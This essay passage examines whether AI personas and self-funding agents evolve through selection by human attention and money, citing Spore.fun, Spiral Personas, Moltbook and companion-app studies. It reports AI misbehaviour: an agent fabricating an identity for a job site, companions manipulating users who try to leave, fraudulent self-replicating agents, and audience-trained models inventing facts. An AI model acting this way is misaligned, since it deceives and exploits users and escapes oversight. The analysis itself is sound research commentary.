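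A milder explanation for part of OpenClaw's popularity may be that people enjoy it as a kind of pet. One commenter on eggsyntax's post thinks that OpenClaw offers little practical benefit for its risks, and that people are fascinated by "having a pet gremlin". People support their pets without expecting them to earn money, and may treat an AI agent the same way.

Douglas draws on the study of parasites to suggest what kind of persona would survive on human support. A parasite that passes between hosts through long, close contact usually does badly if it cripples them, so a persona that depends on a continuing relationship with one user should do fairly little harm. A persona that spreads by getting its user to post about it can do more harm, since the user only has to stay well enough to post, and a public breakdown might attract attention. Once text is online, it can reach new models through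 their training data even if the user does not stay well.

Douglas was writing about relationships, but his reasoning also applies to payments. A persona funded by monthly subscriptions needs its subscribers to stay employed and fond of it. A persona whose fame sells memecoins benefits as soon as people buy, and loses much less if they are ruined a week later. So a persona's source of income might affect how it treats the people who pay.

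He also predicted that by late 2026 the Spiral Personas would have split into distinct strains, some suited to long relationships and others to rapid spread on particular websites. If they all still looked and behaved alike by then, he would take it as evidence against strong selection. He expected that if AI companies tried to suppress the personas, subtler ones would appear within months.

If the performer view is right, successful personas should have attentive operators or devoted followers, and usually both. Most of the money should stay in accounts that people control. A persona should fade soon after people lose interest in it, however much money it has on paper. Better models would make personas both funnier and better at long tasks, so improvement over the years would prove little. A sharper test is whether, among personas using the same model at the same time, the rich ones are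 no better at planning than the poor ones, as this view predicts.

### Workers who outgrow the entertainers

*The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes AI agents that use their earnings to copy themselves. The essay presents its stories as parables, not predictions. In the main one, an engineer gives a coding agent, Agent A, $50 and tells it to find freelance programming jobs. Agent A wins a $40 job to build a web page and spends $30 on model calls, for a profit of $10. Its instructions are to start a copy of itself whenever its balance goes above $150, and to give the copy $50 and everything it has learned.

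Agent A notices that it keeps retrying the same fixes when it debugs, so it tells its copy, Agent B, to log every fix it tries. B solves its first bug with half the tokens. A later descendant wins many more jobs by charging less than the usual rate, and its copies inherit the habit. Another takes on work that is too hard, does not get paid and runs out of money.

The numbers in the story show how strong this kind of selection could be. At a profit of $10 a job, Agent A needs about ten jobs to get from $50 to $150. It keeps $100 after paying for its first copy, so each later copy takes about five jobs. If the debugging log halves the cost of every job, from $30 to $15, the profit rises to $25. The agent then needs about four jobs for its first copy and two for each later one, so it reproduces two and a half times as fast. Being funnier would not directly speed up a persona's copying in this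 way, because somebody would first have to notice and decide to pay for it.

Within six months in the story, Agent A has thousands of descendants and there are too few freelance jobs for them all. Some agents start selling their own software, while others take deposits for work they never do. Honest agents that have lost money to the cheats set up an escrow service so that agents can trade safely. The underlying models don't improve during this time. The essay compares the agents to humans, who went from hunting mammoths to landing on the Moon with much the same brains, and argues that better tools and accumulated knowledge could let agents advance in the same way.

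Entertainers have a small place in the essay's imagined world. Only two of its seven closing scenes from ordinary life involve a persona that people like. One is a very funny anonymous account on X, which earns nothing in the story and might belong to a human. The other is an online girlfriend whose admirer helps pay her bills. Most of the remaining scenes are about businesses that do good work and never disclose who or what runs them.

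The commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* who expected the first replicating agents to be incompetent scammers also suggests that honest work would dominate later. Fraud, blackmail, hacking and theft make up a small part of the economy compared with mutually beneficial trade. If that stays true, most self-replicating agents should be ones that people are glad to have around and trade with.

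The comparison is between trade and crime, but the reasoning extends to gifts. People spend far more on work they want done than on presents for fictional characters. Copies are also more useful to a worker. A second copy of a good programmer can take a second job, while a second copy of a comedian tells similar jokes to the same followers, whose time is limited. But a comedian has less need of copies, since one good post can reach millions of people.

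There is a little evidence about where agents look for money when they need it. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra told two agents to earn money by any means necessary. Every $100 they deposited would buy them a million more tokens, and they would "die" if they ran out of tokens. One agent believed it had 10,000 tokens left and the other believed it had a million. Neither used the real internet, and a separate model generated the websites they visited and the emails they received.

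Both agents looked for freelance jobs, rewards for finding security bugs, surveys and sign-up bonuses. In an earlier trial, an agent emailed website owners offering a $75 audit. The agent with more tokens joined a site that tips people for answering questions. It also invented a name, a date of birth and an education for a job platform that had asked for its real identity. The agent with fewer tokens refused to cheat. Neither earned anything, and Chopra does not report that either tried to build an audience.

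This suggests that models think of work before fame, but it is weak evidence about which pays better. The richer agent's run stopped after 50 turns, and an audience takes weeks or months to build. Both agents also concluded early that they were in a simulation, where there would have been nobody to entertain.

People who expect agents to earn their own living disagree about whether they will do so honestly. McCulloch, whose post on a coming "Rogue Agent Explosion" inspired Chopra's experiment, imagines somebody giving much the same instruction to an agent without working safeguards. Profitable agents would then multiply and improve, some of them through crime, and he expects the result to be mostly invisible and bad for humanity. In a discussion of *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an essay on the same forum, one participant argues that legitimate companies running automated businesses would leave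 the criminal opportunities to rogue agents. Someone replying doubts that large numbers of agents running on the best models, which are expensive, could cover their costs.

Competition from companies is a serious difficulty for the worker view. eggsyntax expects agents to compete well for jobs because they can work for much less than a human, but their rivals would increasingly be companies that run the same models at the same prices. A company also has a bank account and a legal identity, and unhappy customers can sue it. An agent on its own has no obvious advantage at honest work. An entertainer may be better protected from this competition, because fans of one character will not necessarily accept a cheaper one.

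If the worker view is right, self-funding agents should earn most of their money from customers, and the share from fans should shrink as models improve. Agents should compete on price and reliability. Their personas should become bland, and many customers would probably not know or care that they had hired a machine. Famous personas supported by fans would still exist, but they would be a small minority. If McCulloch is right about crime, much of the income should instead come from victims.

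### Where the views part

All three views could be partly right. A gift might start an agent that later lives on wages, while other personas live on fans who never let them near a wallet. The views lead to different expectations on six questions:

- Do personas that attract more money leave more copies, and do the copies inherit the traits that attracted it?
- Which traits do people pay for, and is apparent independence one of them?
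- Does attention bring in enough money, for long enough, to cover the cost of running a persona?
- Who can spend money raised in a persona's name, and who can switch off the computers it runs on?
- Can an agent earn more by selling work than by keeping an audience?
- When people favour charming personas, do they also end up with personas that are better at planning and practical tasks?

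## Whether personas are really under selection

Breeders could create new kinds of dog because dogs differed from one another, puppies took after their parents, and the dogs that people liked had more puppies. Selection among personas needs the same three conditions:

- Variation: the personas differ from one another.
- Inheritance: a copy takes after the persona it came from.
- Differential copying: some personas leave more copies than others, and they do so because of traits that the copies inherit.

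If one of these is missing, the population may still change, but human taste is not breeding it.

Software easily provides variation and inheritance. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth et al., 2026) points out that an agent can pass its prompts, memory files and settings to its descendants, and that a change to any of them can act as a mutation. Every generation shares the underlying model as a baseline. A persona's text can outlast the product it came from. The prompt for Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, leaked in 2023, and *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models were given it and told fairy tales as Sydney.

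Differential copying is harder to establish because it involves a claim about causes. Suppose ten comic personas leave thirty copies and ten solemn ones leave ten, so that three quarters of the new generation are comic. If the comic personas launched during a memecoin boom and the solemn ones during a slump, the difference may be due to the market and not to the jokes.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun made the link from money to copying automatic. Marvin Tong and Phala Network, a company that rents out computing power for cryptocurrency, launched it on 25 December 2024 as a contest in which AI agents had to earn money, reproduce or die. Hu and Rong followed it from January to April 2025 in *Spore in the Wild* (2025). They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain and held two hour-long interviews with the developers.

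Each agent first launched its own memecoin on pump.fun, the website where GOAT had started, and promoted it on X. The money was supposed to pay for the sealed hardware the agent ran on. If the token's market value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The software then created a wallet and a token for the child and copied the parent's "genome", a file of settings such as how often to post. Random changes to these settings were meant to provide variation. An agent that missed the target within a fixed period, such as 14 days, had to delete itself and leave any remaining money to a common fund.

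People could influence the agents by talking to them on X, trading their tokens, or voting. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a parent's token voted on proposals for the characteristics and purpose of its children. This was closer to design than to selection, because the voters chose the traits before anyone had seen how they worked. Selection could only come afterwards, when traders decided which children to back.

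The family tree grew quickly and then shrank:

| Generation | Agents | Average number of children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A population can sustain itself only if each agent leaves at least one successor on average, and from the third generation on, the agents left fewer than that. By 18 May 2025, all thirteen descendants were dead. The original agent was still running, with a token worth $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet.

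Some agents left more copies than others, but there is little sign that inherited traits were the reason. Hu and Rong conclude that hype affected the agents' chances more than anything in their original design. The first agent's two children, Adam and Eve, had identical genomes. Speculators put large sums into both tokens almost as soon as they launched, when they can hardly have known what either agent was like. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" then. Hu and Rong also mention a later "meme-coin winter", and a falling market would have made it harder for every agent to reach $500,000, whatever its settings.

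The clearest adaptation came from the developers. Snipers, traders or bots that watch for new tokens, monitored the parents' wallets and bought up each child's token the moment it appeared. This left ordinary buyers with little and ruined early launches. The developers responded by having a parent spread its money across seven possible tokens and keep the one that snipers had affected least. Legitimate buyers complained, so the next version launched candidates at random and announced one only when the trading looked normal.

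Hu and Rong compare this to an arms race between predators and prey. But prey evolve defences because the animals that happen to have better ones leave more young, whereas here people noticed a problem and rewrote the software. Hu and Rong acknowledge that such repairs make it less clear whether the agents were evolving by themselves.

Adam and Eve also began to behave differently, although they shared a genome and a model. Each stored the replies it received on X, which influenced what it wrote later. After about two weeks, a developer suggested letting the community add "DNA" to their children. Adam posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then wrote separate rules for the two families. Adam's descendants would have no protection from snipers, in the hope that a few would succeed spectacularly while most died. Eve's would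 accept proposals from people and set aside fixed shares of their money for running costs and other purposes.

Hu and Rong call this a kind of "cultural speciation", but two agents are thin evidence for that. A language model can give opposite answers to the same question when the preceding text differs, and sometimes even when it doesn't. Hu and Rong acknowledge that nobody could reliably reproduce the split. The split shows that memories can create variation, but the difference became heritable only when Tong wrote it into the rules.

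Thirteen descendants are too few to detect an effect of the genome unless it is very strong. Spore.fun shows that people can build a system for selection by attention and run it for several generations, but it is unknown whether the system favoured any particular kind of persona.

### How Spiral Personas spread

The Spiral Personas, mystical characters that many GPT-4o users believed they had awakened, had no token and no threshold for reproduction. Their admirers mostly gave them time and labour rather than money. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez calls the prompts that users shared to awaken more of them "seeds", and the files they saved to restore a particular one "spores".

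Typically, a user awakens a persona, sometimes with a seed found online. The user then introduces it on Reddit in a post that the persona mostly wrote, and soon most of the account's posts are by or about the persona. Eventually the pair publish their own seeds. The cycle is complete if another user tries one of these seeds and the same thing happens.

The texts do have some effect. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, which users considered less prone to such behaviour than GPT-4o, and about half of them produced a persona of the expected kind. One commenter, who had spent months in what he later recognised as something like mania, had condensed his persona into a short text. He reported that it brought back the same character on models from several companies, although models that reason at length before answering tended to drop the role. So a persona can be inherited through text, but how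 well depends on the model.

Lopez read Reddit accounts by hand to collect the cases, and avoided using AI in case it tampered with the results. She recorded 115 cases, saw many more that she did not record, and got through about half of a directory of relevant forums. From this she guessed that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands of cases in total.

This was a reasonable way to discover a phenomenon that nobody had described properly, but it is a poor way to test for selection. Lopez could only find personas whose users posted about them. Her sample would miss a persona that kept its user happily talking in private, so it can't show whether personas that encourage posting leave more copies than those that don't. It also doesn't record who got which seed from whom, which a family tree would require. One reader asked why she had not interviewed the users.

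### Common descent or a common model

Spiral Personas resemble one another closely. This could be because they descend from the same few seeds, or because the same model produced most of them. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* compares the second possibility to prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease. A prion makes other proteins misfold in the same way, but it passes on very little information, since those proteins could already take that shape. A seed might similarly trigger something GPT-4o was already disposed to do.

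The timing fits this explanation. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months and then a sudden rise at the start of April. Seeds passing from person to person would more likely have produced a gradual rise. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o on 27 March, and Lopez considers that update the most likely cause. On 10 April OpenAI let ChatGPT remember past conversations, which many users credited with helping their persona develop. Some users were also upset to find that other people had published what they thought were their own private insights. Lopez takes this as a sign that the main themes arose independently in most cases.

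*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, an essay from May 2026, adds that GPT-4o started most of the cases, while other models could keep a persona going but rarely started one. This is a fact about the models rather than the personas. Language models also learn from much the same text, and the users were reading and copying one another's posts, so when two personas use the same unusual word, it is hard to tell whether one got it from the other.

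*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these possibilities with an experiment that bred messages for AI agents to adopt and pass on. A language model wrote variations on a message, the researchers scored them by how well they spread, and the best ones became the basis for the next round. This is selection, and it produced messages that spread better. But the researchers supplied the scoring and the copying, which would have to happen without them on the open internet.

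Inheritance was unreliable. As the messages passed along a chain of up to ten agents, many lost their original content but continued to spread just as well. One began as praise for American dominance and ended as a remark about the type of computer the agents were running on. Talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance also kept appearing in messages about quite different subjects. Papadopoulos and colleagues think models may associate these themes with the spread of ideas. If so, two personas can both talk like Spiral Personas without sharing an ancestor.

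### Douglas's argument about the pattern

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas treats the pattern of text and ideas, not the persona, as the thing that gets copied. Suppose two seeds produce equally affectionate personas that users like equally, but one seed also contains a request to share it. That seed will probably spread more widely. Selection would favour the request, and an observer who looked only at the personas' characters would miss why that seed spread more.

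A sincere persona can be part of a harmful pattern, so Douglas recommends caution, but he does not think this justifies ignoring what such personas say.

Long relationships with users favour mild patterns, while public posts and training data leave room for more harmful ones. Douglas adds a route in which models pass the pattern directly to one another, without people. Nothing on that route selects against harming humans, though nothing obviously selects for it either. He is concerned because many of the worst human pandemics came from animals.

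The route through training data is slower, because a pattern spreads this way only when a company trains a new model on it. But it may not need much text. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later told people who asked for medical information that the condition was real.

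Douglas expects distinct strains because he thinks one pattern cannot be good at spreading by every route. This is the weakest step in his argument, because anyone can paste a request to share into a text meant for private use, whereas a tapeworm can't acquire a gene from the flu. Douglas recognises that such mixing could make strains less stable, but he guesses that mixing will be fairly hard, partly because a strong sense of identity seems to help these personas spread.

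He also said that personas using several routes at once would count against the whole approach. Lopez's cases already looked like that in 2025. The same user might have a long relationship with a persona, post its seeds on Reddit, and publish its manifestos for future models to learn from.

### How the forecast has fared

Douglas predicted that the strains would appear by late 2026. The available evidence is thin and does not show them. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, published in August 2026, describes communities interested in AI sentience as converging on the same themes and images, including recursion, awakening, mirrors and portals, with the spiral at the centre. Douglas had also predicted that useful behaviour, such as asking for continued existence, would last, while decorative features like spirals would be more likely to drift or disappear. The spiral seems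 to have lasted, but the passage cites Lopez's 2025 account for it, so some of the evidence may be old.

The number of personas appears to have fallen. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, a moderator of a Reddit forum about controlling AI estimated that the forum was getting between a third and a half as many submissions of this kind as when he started. Another commenter, apparently Lopez, rechecked the cases she first tracked and found only about half still active in December 2025. Both figures are informal impressions rather than published data. A third commenter thought new cases had stopped forming on a large scale once GPT-4o was gone.

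OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, the model that suited Spiral Personas best, was a kind of natural experiment. If the personas had been under strong selection, seeds that worked on newer models should have spread afterward, as resistant bacteria do when a patient takes an antibiotic. Some of Lopez's seeds did work on GPT-5, but the personas still declined, which suggests that GPT-4o had contributed more to them than the seeds did.

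The lack of distinct strains counts against strong selection by Douglas's test, though he allowed for a slower result. If each generation takes days or weeks and the number of people involved stays small, there may not have been enough generations for strains to separate. Mild strains in private conversations would also be hard to see. For now, weak selection remains possible, but his forecast does not support anything stronger.

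### Whether Darwin applies at all

One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* thinks the evolutionary comparison is fundamentally mistaken. Organisms copy their genomes with occasional errors, and the errors that help survival become more common. A company copies a model's weights exactly. Training adjusts those weights to predict text or earn rewards, so a persona's behaviour is a by-product of training rather than the result of many generations of reproduction. The commenter expects a capable AI to behave like a parasite when that serves its goals and to stop when it doesn't, without a population of less successful parasites having to die out first.

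The objection holds for the weights, but personas also consist of text, which people copy and alter all the time. Selection requires neither DNA nor random variation. A breeder who deliberately crosses two dogs is still selecting if she keeps the puppies she likes and breeds from them. Similarly, operators can edit a persona deliberately, and patrons can then determine which versions survive.

Somebody argued that AIs could improve their messages directly, without waiting for selection. Douglas replied with a comparison to human culture. People developed effective ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked, because the successful methods persisted. He thinks an AI's reasoning about what will spread might likewise cover only a small part of what trial and error can find, but he says he is very unsure about this.

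Training is a serious rival explanation, because it lets users' preferences shape personas without any persona reproducing. Another commenter describes how Spiral Personas could arise this way. A model rewarded when users stay engaged or click an approval button would learn to write vaguely spiritual text whenever a conversation drifts that way, since some people love it. The company would then release the model with this habit to millions of users in a single update. Users' approval would have strongly influenced the personas without anyone paying to keep a particular one running.

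Selection and model updates should change a population of personas differently over time. Under selection, some variants multiply and others disappear, while each persona can stay much the same. When a company updates the model, existing personas change together, possibly overnight.

### Luck, imitation and editing

Chance can also make one kind of persona take over. Suppose people like two personas equally, one cheerful and one gloomy, and each has an even chance of becoming popular through hype and being copied. Half the time exactly one of them succeeds, and the whole next generation shares its temperament. With fifty of each, about twenty-five of each would usually succeed, and the balance would barely change. Biologists call random shifts like these drift, which is strongest in small populations.

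A large population can behave like a small one if a few members get nearly all the attention. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an analysis that found a Gini coefficient of 0.979 for upvotes on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. A coefficient of 0 means every account received the same number of upvotes, and 1 means a single account received them all. If patrons' money is anywhere near as concentrated, the tastes and accidents behind a few successes could determine what most personas are like.

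Imitation is harder to separate from selection. According to Hu and Rong, after Truth Terminal became famous, developers created ElizaOS, free software that lets anyone run an agent with a social media account and a crypto wallet. Thousands of such agents followed. Other people made them at their own expense, trying to reproduce Truth Terminal's success. The agents did not inherit its files, and its money did not pay for them, though they can look like its offspring. The jokes and the token were public, so they were easier to copy than the hours Ayrey spent choosing between drafts.

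Imitation can still spread popular traits, and one could call this cultural selection. But it works differently from a persona's income buying its copies. If imitators bring their own money, a thrifty persona gains no more imitators than an equally famous one that wastes everything. That is a problem for the seed-money view, which relies on thrifty personas lasting longer and leaving more descendants.

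Moltbook shows how easily human activity can pass for something agents did themselves. The site became famous in early 2026 when its agents appeared to found a religion about crustaceans and publish manifestos against humanity. An observer might have concluded that certain ideas were spreading because agents found them appealing. Li looked for signs of human involvement in the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents were activated by a timer, so an agent left alone should have posted at fairly regular intervals, and a person telling it to post would have made the intervals less regular.

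For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. About 15% of the accounts had a ratio below 0.5, which Li takes to mean that they were acting autonomously. About 55% had a ratio above 1, suggesting that people were prompting them, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

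Irregular posting can have other causes, such as an unreliable server, and it showed no relationship with the other signs of human involvement that Li checked, such as promotional language. But the method gained some support after a security breach shut Moltbook down for about 44 hours and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Nearly 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened had irregular timing, as one would expect if people were actively using those accounts.

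Counting copies can mislead as well. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's data, with timing so coordinated that Li concluded they were a bot farm. Measuring fitness by the amount of text an agent left behind would have ranked them as the most successful agents on the site. Their share fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened.

Editing can change a population without any persona multiplying or dying. If ten operators each notice that jokes bring in more tips than philosophy and rewrite their personas to joke more, all ten personas become funnier, but there are still ten, each with the same operator. Truth Terminal changed in much this way when Ayrey's lab tried to teach it kinder values. Patrons' preferences may well have guided the operators, but the operators decided what to change and can reverse it at any time.

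A better experiment could separate these explanations by giving several operators identical copies of a few different personas, with equal promotion budgets, and letting each copy's income pay for more copies. If the same persona did best in most trials, its inherited traits would be the likely reason. If identical copies fared as differently from one another as unrelated personas did, luck or the operators would matter more.

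*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* suggests training two models that are identical except that only one learns from text about Spiral Personas. Researchers would ask both models neutral questions about the gap between one chat and the next. If the model that had never seen such text still produced the same unusual vocabulary, it could not have inherited that vocabulary from earlier personas. A quicker version, which the essay says would take a weekend, would ask the same questions of models released before the boom in these personas.

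## Which traits bring in attention and money

If patronage selects among personas, the traits it favors depend on who is paying. A persona that delights an investor who sends one large gift may bore a lonely subscriber who pays every month. This section compares novelty, outrage, flattery (praise and agreement), intimacy (seeming to know and care about one particular person), and reliability (honesty, usefulness and staying in character).

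The table gives a best guess at whether each trait brings in attention or money. Guesses marked with an asterisk are based on measurements of what people did or said. The others are inferred from single cases or from how each kind of payment works. Only the row on tips draws on records of real payments.

| Payer | Novelty | Flattery | Intimacy | Outrage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wealthy patron | strongly | probably | unclear | unclear | a little |
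| A crowd giving tips | strongly* | unclear | yes* | sometimes* | yes, as a steady character* |
| Long-term subscribers | fades* | unclear | in moderation* | probably not | probably |
| Advertisers | yes | probably | if it brings people back | probably | a little |
| Token speculators | strongly | hardly | hardly | probably | hardly |

### Five kinds of payer

Nobody has measured what wealthy patrons want. Marc Andreessen's grant to Truth Terminal suggests that novelty helps, since he found commercial chatbots annoying, but this is a single case. One rich donor can sustain a persona that hardly anyone else likes, so such patrons should make the population of personas more varied. Flattery probably works better on a single donor than on a crowd, since a persona can adapt to what one person likes to hear. Reliability matters less when the donor gives once and expects nothing back.

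The best evidence on tips concerns Neuro-sama, an AI character with an animated avatar that chats with viewers on the streaming site Twitch. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 of its fans, interviewed 12, and compared about 21 hours of its streams with slightly more from each of two human streamers who use animated avatars. Nine in ten fans said unpredictability had been important in attracting them. Consistency helped keep them, and 83% saw a coherent personality in Neuro-sama's behaviour. One interviewee liked that it never breaks character, whereas the human behind an avatar sometimes does. Many viewers were also indignant during a birthday stream for a second character, Evil Neuro, because they felt it was getting less than its fair share, and some became committed fans out of sympathy.

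In the survey, 42% had paid something. Of those, 81% wanted to express affection for the character and 77% wanted to support Vedal, its developer, so part of the money was for a human. Viewers also seem to pay for influence over the show. They can pay to have a message highlighted, and 85% of the paid messages to Neuro-sama tried to steer the show with a question or a command, while more than half of those to the human streamers only reacted to something that had already happened. About 1.6% of the people who chatted during Neuro-sama's streams sent a paid message, compared with 1.2% and 0.8% for the human streamers. However, the comparison covers only two human streamers, and the survey offered a chance to win a Neuro-sama plush toy, so it attracted unusually keen fans.

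A persona can profit from seeming to have a mind of its own while taking directions from whoever pays. Some fans became attached to Neuro-sama after hearing it argue that its emotions were real. Yet 72% also called it a technical project by excellent developers, and most of the paid messages bought influence over what it said next.

A persona funded by subscriptions has to stay appealing after the novelty wears off. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the user. In the first conversation, people rated them about 11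 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. If both trends stayed linear, the cold versions would catch up in about the seventh week, though such trends often level off. Moderate warmth was the most appealing, and people did not find the warm versions any more helpful than the cold ones.

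Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Participants became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions, and 23% showed signs of wanting the model more while liking it less. Nobody in the trial had to pay, so it does not show whether subscribers renew because they enjoy a persona or because they would miss it. A very warm persona would gradually lose its advantage if they renew for enjoyment, but might keep it if they renew out of attachment.

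Advertisers pay for visits and viewing time. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested five popular companion apps and found that all of them had design tricks to increase spending or use. One of them, HiWaifu, plays a full-screen video advert whenever a user opens a chat and suggests similar characters whenever they close one. The app presumably earns as much from a visit to one character as to another. A persona on HiWaifu therefore needs to give people a reason to come back soon, but they need not be attached enough to follow it to another app. Outrage probably helps, since it makes people read and share, though some advertisers would not want their names beside it.

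Token speculators buy what they expect other people to find exciting. Traders on Spore.fun, for example, bought into agents they could have known little about. Speculators care about an agent's reliability only until they sell. A persona that depends on them needs to talk about its token and write posts that spread within hours, whether the posts are funny, shocking or infuriating.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

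A company that earns more when people stay longer on its app has an incentive to make leaving difficult. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The companion's reply was manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. It was never manipulative on Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. The reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it gives 31%. PolyBuzz and Talkie carry advertising, which fits the idea that payment for viewing time encourages manipulation, but so does Chai, which had the lowest rate of the other five apps.

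*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. An AI companion that begs a user to stay can be manipulating her even if it says nothing false.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 adults read a reply on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

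| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent, on average | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer, so an operator who earns by the minute would gain from any of them. An operator who depends on subscriptions would do best with the cliffhanger hint, which produced the most messages and no greater wish to leave, even though people recognised it as manipulative. Selection by subscribers should therefore remove begging and keep these hints. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, three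 quarters repeated that they were leaving.

These people had known the companion for at most 15 minutes, and begging may work better on users who are already attached. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that a companion that simulates distress appeals to the user's urge to look after it as well as their need for company. Interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) fit this. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love, and she did. Another user complained that he was tired of studying, and his companion turned the conversation to its own needs. Such replies could feel unnatural, but users still found themselves comforting the companion. Interviews cannot show how often this happens or whether it leads to more payments. If it does, the most profitable persona would be easy-going at first and become needy once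 the user is attached.

### Moloch's Bargain

The farewell experiments compared replies that researchers had chosen in advance. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead let an audience's choices shape a model, then examined how it had changed. They use the title to mean winning a competition by sacrificing good behaviour.

The study used two small models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, short campaign speeches based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of every message, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, who read both versions and chose the one they would buy from, vote for or "like". Their personalities came from a collection of character sketches that included Dorothy from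 *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing version and trains the model to imitate the winner, including the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. Each run made one pass through 1,024 products, candidates or articles, and the tests used 1,024 new ones. GPT-4o checked the results for misleading sales claims and for "disinformation", which here meant numbers that were not in the source.

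In the table, a gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original. If a cell has two figures, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate, in points | Problem | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | Misleading claims | 0.91% | 1.43% / 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | Misleading claims | 2.28% | 2.41% / 2.60% |
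| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | Invented numbers | 5.70% | 6.97% / 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | Invented numbers | 5.08% | 6.41% / 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | Invented numbers | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | Invented numbers | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% |

Populist language in the campaign speeches also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 24–25% for Llama. Encouragement of dangerous or illegal behaviour in social media posts rose a little but stayed below 2%.

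The relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute ones. With text feedback, Qwen's rate of invented numbers on social media rose by 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's fell from about 80 posts to 57, although its posts also became more popular. Some of the inventions were small, such as a post that put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78.

Harm and success did not always rise together. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly more persuasive. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The version of Llama with the 6.3-point gain made misleading claims in 2.41% of its pitches, up from 2.28%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

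El and Zou also checked whether people agreed with the simulated shoppers. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, covering 49 products in all. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the simulation's 55.9%. This gives some support for using simulated audiences, but it covers one model and one task, and nobody had to buy anything. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

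A second set of runs described the audience only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Win rates rose more on average than in the first set, and populist language and misleading pitches increased again. But invented numbers in campaign speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly. The side effects of pleasing an audience seem to depend a good deal on the audience.

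Rejection fine-tuning resembles selective breeding because the model produces variants, the audience chooses among them, and only the chosen ones influence the next version. So the experiment shows that an audience can make a trait more common without asking for it. The simulated readers may have liked specific details, and a model that includes more of them will sometimes make them up. With text feedback, Qwen and Llama both ended up inventing numbers in about 5% of their posts, though one rose to that level and the other fell to it. The two models also finished at similar levels with the second audience. Perhaps the audience had a preferred amount of detail, but with only two models this could be coincidence.

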